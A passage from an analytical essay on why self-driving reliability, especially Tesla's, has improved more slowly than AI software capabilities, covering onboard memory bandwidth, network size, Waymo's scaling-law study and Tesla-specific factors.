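Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of memory, is one of the limits on how large a network the chip can run. Suppose a network has 10 billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, and each takes up one byte. To run the network ten times a second, reading every parameter from memory each time, the chip must move 100 gigabytes a second. A chip with an eighth of the bandwidth could run a network only an eighth as large at that speed.

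The HW3 computer, which Tesla installed from early 2019 to early 2023, has one-eighth of the memory bandwidth of its successor, HW4, according to Electrek (2026). Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) reports that Musk admitted millions of cars with the older equipment cannot drive unsupervised. Tesla therefore planned a "distilled" version 14 of its driving software for them, a smaller network trained to imitate the full one.

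If on-board computing held reliability back, larger networks and better computers should have brought gains. The known changes are consistent with that:

| Step | Change in network or computer | Change in miles per critical disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| Build 12.6.4 to 13.2.9 | HW3 to HW4 | 1.9-fold |
| Build 13.2.9 to 14.2.2.5 | network planned to be about three times larger | 2.7-fold |
| Version 14 to 15 | from about 1 billion to 10 billion parameters | 25-fold, by Tesla's claim |

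Not a Tesla App is the source for the version 14 plan and also reports that HW4's memory limits the network's context, the information it can take into account at once. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, gave the parameter counts for version 15, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *马斯克称特斯拉FSD v15实景视图仅动用AI4芯片一个TRIP加速器一半算力* (2026). Tesla also changed its training and data between versions, so the table cannot isolate the effect of size.

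Version 15 also suggests HW4 was not yet at its limit. Tesla made the network ten times larger for the same generation of computer, so either the computer must have had spare capacity or Tesla must have found a more efficient way to run the network. Musk says the new on-screen view of the road uses half of one of the chip's three neural-network accelerators, so Tesla can apparently spare about a sixth of the chip's accelerator capacity for a display. Hardware was probably a firm limit for older cars, but the limit for newer ones seems to have been how large a network Tesla could train and run efficiently.

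Tesla is still adding capacity to its onboard computers. Electrek (2026) reports that it has shipped a revised computer, AI4.5, and announced another, AI4 Plus, for 2027. If reliability improves with these computers but not in older cars running the same software, that would be better evidence of a hardware limit than any comparison between versions.

### Waymo's scaling study

Language models improve predictably as developers increase computing power, data and model size together. If driving models did not, that would explain their slower progress. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested this at Waymo in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. They trained 84 networks, ranging from 900,000 to 118 million parameters, on 5.6 million miles of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. Each network received five seconds of information about the road, traffic lights and nearby road users,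 then predicted how eight of those users would move over the next 11 seconds.

The researchers used seven computing budgets and found the network size that gave the lowest prediction error for each. If C is the amount of training computation, the best number of parameters N and of training examples D grew as

N ∝ C^0.63 and D ∝ C^0.44.

With ten times as much computation, the best driving network is about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same computation, the best driving network was about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model. The researchers suspect that this is partly because most driving is routine, so a network needs a lot of data to learn the unusual parts. They also suggest that driving requires less stored knowledge than language. The smaller size makes a good driving network easier to fit into a car than the size of language models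 would suggest.

A network that predicts better does not necessarily drive better, so the researchers also tested the networks' driving in simulation. They briefly retrained each network to follow a route, then ran it for 30 seconds at a time, with the network choosing a new action every tenth of a second. A run failed if the car collided or if it travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Networks trained with more computation failed less often. Some earlier studies had found that prediction scores were a poor guide to driving performance, but they compared networks with different designs, while Waymo's networks differed only in scale.

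The study shows that driving improves with scale, but not that it will keep improving at a steady rate. The results fit best when the researchers added a constant, a level of error that more computation does not remove. If computation could eliminate only 60 of every 100 failures, even an unlimited amount would make the car only 2.5 times as reliable, or 1.3 doublings. The researchers think their constant may come from limited data, overlapping examples and the simplified information the networks received about each scene, so better inputs might lower it. They also warn that they tested too narrow a range of computation to establish a scaling law for driving performance.

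The exponents imply that a network ten times larger needs about 39 times as much computation and five times as many examples. Applying them to Tesla means extrapolating far beyond what Waymo tested, because version 15 is about 85 times larger than Waymo's largest test network and works from camera images. Examples of human driving are plentiful. Tesla says its manually driven cars cover over 30 billion miles a year in the United States, which equals the study's entire mileage every two hours, although Tesla does not collect video of all of it.

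### Starting level

Another commenter on METR's preliminary chart noticed that horizons seemed to grow faster in fields where they started out short. Driving started with a fairly long horizon, so its slow growth might be part of a general pattern in which growth slows in the leading fields and the others catch up.

The evidence that horizons grow faster in fields where they start shorter is weak. With nine fields, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.67 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Measurement error can also create this pattern. Suppose the horizons in two fields both grow from 10 to 40 minutes, but the starting horizon is measured as 5 minutes in one field and 20 in the other. The first will appear to have grown eightfold and the second only twofold. Computer use is also a counterexample, since it started far behind software but did not catch up.

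Longer horizons have not grown more slowly within individual fields either. Software horizons have grown faster as they have lengthened, and Tesla's fastest measured growth came after its horizon had tripled.

### Tesla or driving in general

Some of the slow growth could be specific to Tesla. According to the Reuters investigation, the Utah office roughly doubled its staff in the six months before Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, and worked mainly on making that launch go smoothly. One former employee said that Tesla trained the cars extensively for particular manoeuvres on certain streets. That work would do little to help the tracker's volunteers, who drive all over North America, and may help explain why their figures improved so little before version 14.

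Tesla also has to keep its computers cheap enough to put in every car it sells. SemiAnalysis reported that during development and early testing, Waymo and Cruise equipped their cars with graphics processors that cost ten times more. But cheap computers are probably not the main reason for Tesla's slow growth, because Waymo's airbag crashes suggest a doubling time close to Tesla's. Even the fast end of that rough estimate, a doubling about every nine months, is much slower than recent growth on software tasks.

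Data from other companies do little to settle the question. Zoox's rapid growth in California's reports is based on few disengagements, and Tesla's robotaxis are too new to show a trend. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reports the total that Tesla announced in December 2026, but it is unclear how many of those miles were unsupervised. The slow trend therefore seems to come mostly from driving itself, though Tesla's choices probably contributed before version 14.

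### The faster gains of 2025 and 2026

No single cause explains both the gap between driving and software and Tesla's recent acceleration. Driving is harder to practice and score, which can explain why it improved more slowly throughout. But this would explain the acceleration only if Tesla had found a much better way to train, for example in simulation. More data is a poor explanation for the acceleration, because mileage also rose quickly when reliability was not improving. Larger networks fit the timing best, since Tesla introduced them in versions 14 and 15.

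Independent figures for version 15, which has a network ten times larger, will help test whether network size limited version 14. If the distance between critical disengagements stays near 2,000 miles, size was probably not the limit. A large gain would support the size explanation but not prove it, because version 15 also has a new vision system trained on millions of internet videos.

These causes would affect other physical work differently. A robot that folds laundry has the same gap between simulation and reality, but its failures do little harm, so it can practise on real clothes. A camera may be able to score the result. The robot can also work slowly or send difficult decisions to a larger computer elsewhere. Mistakes by a surgical robot would do much more harm.

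Robots in most jobs have far fewer human examples to learn from than cars do. Baniodeh and colleagues found that ten miles of watching other road users were as useful for training as two or three miles demonstrated by Waymo's own drivers. Every car on a busy road provides such examples, but few workplaces have cameras that record people's hand movements in similar detail. Scarce data may therefore be a bigger obstacle for many kinds of manual work than it has been for Tesla.
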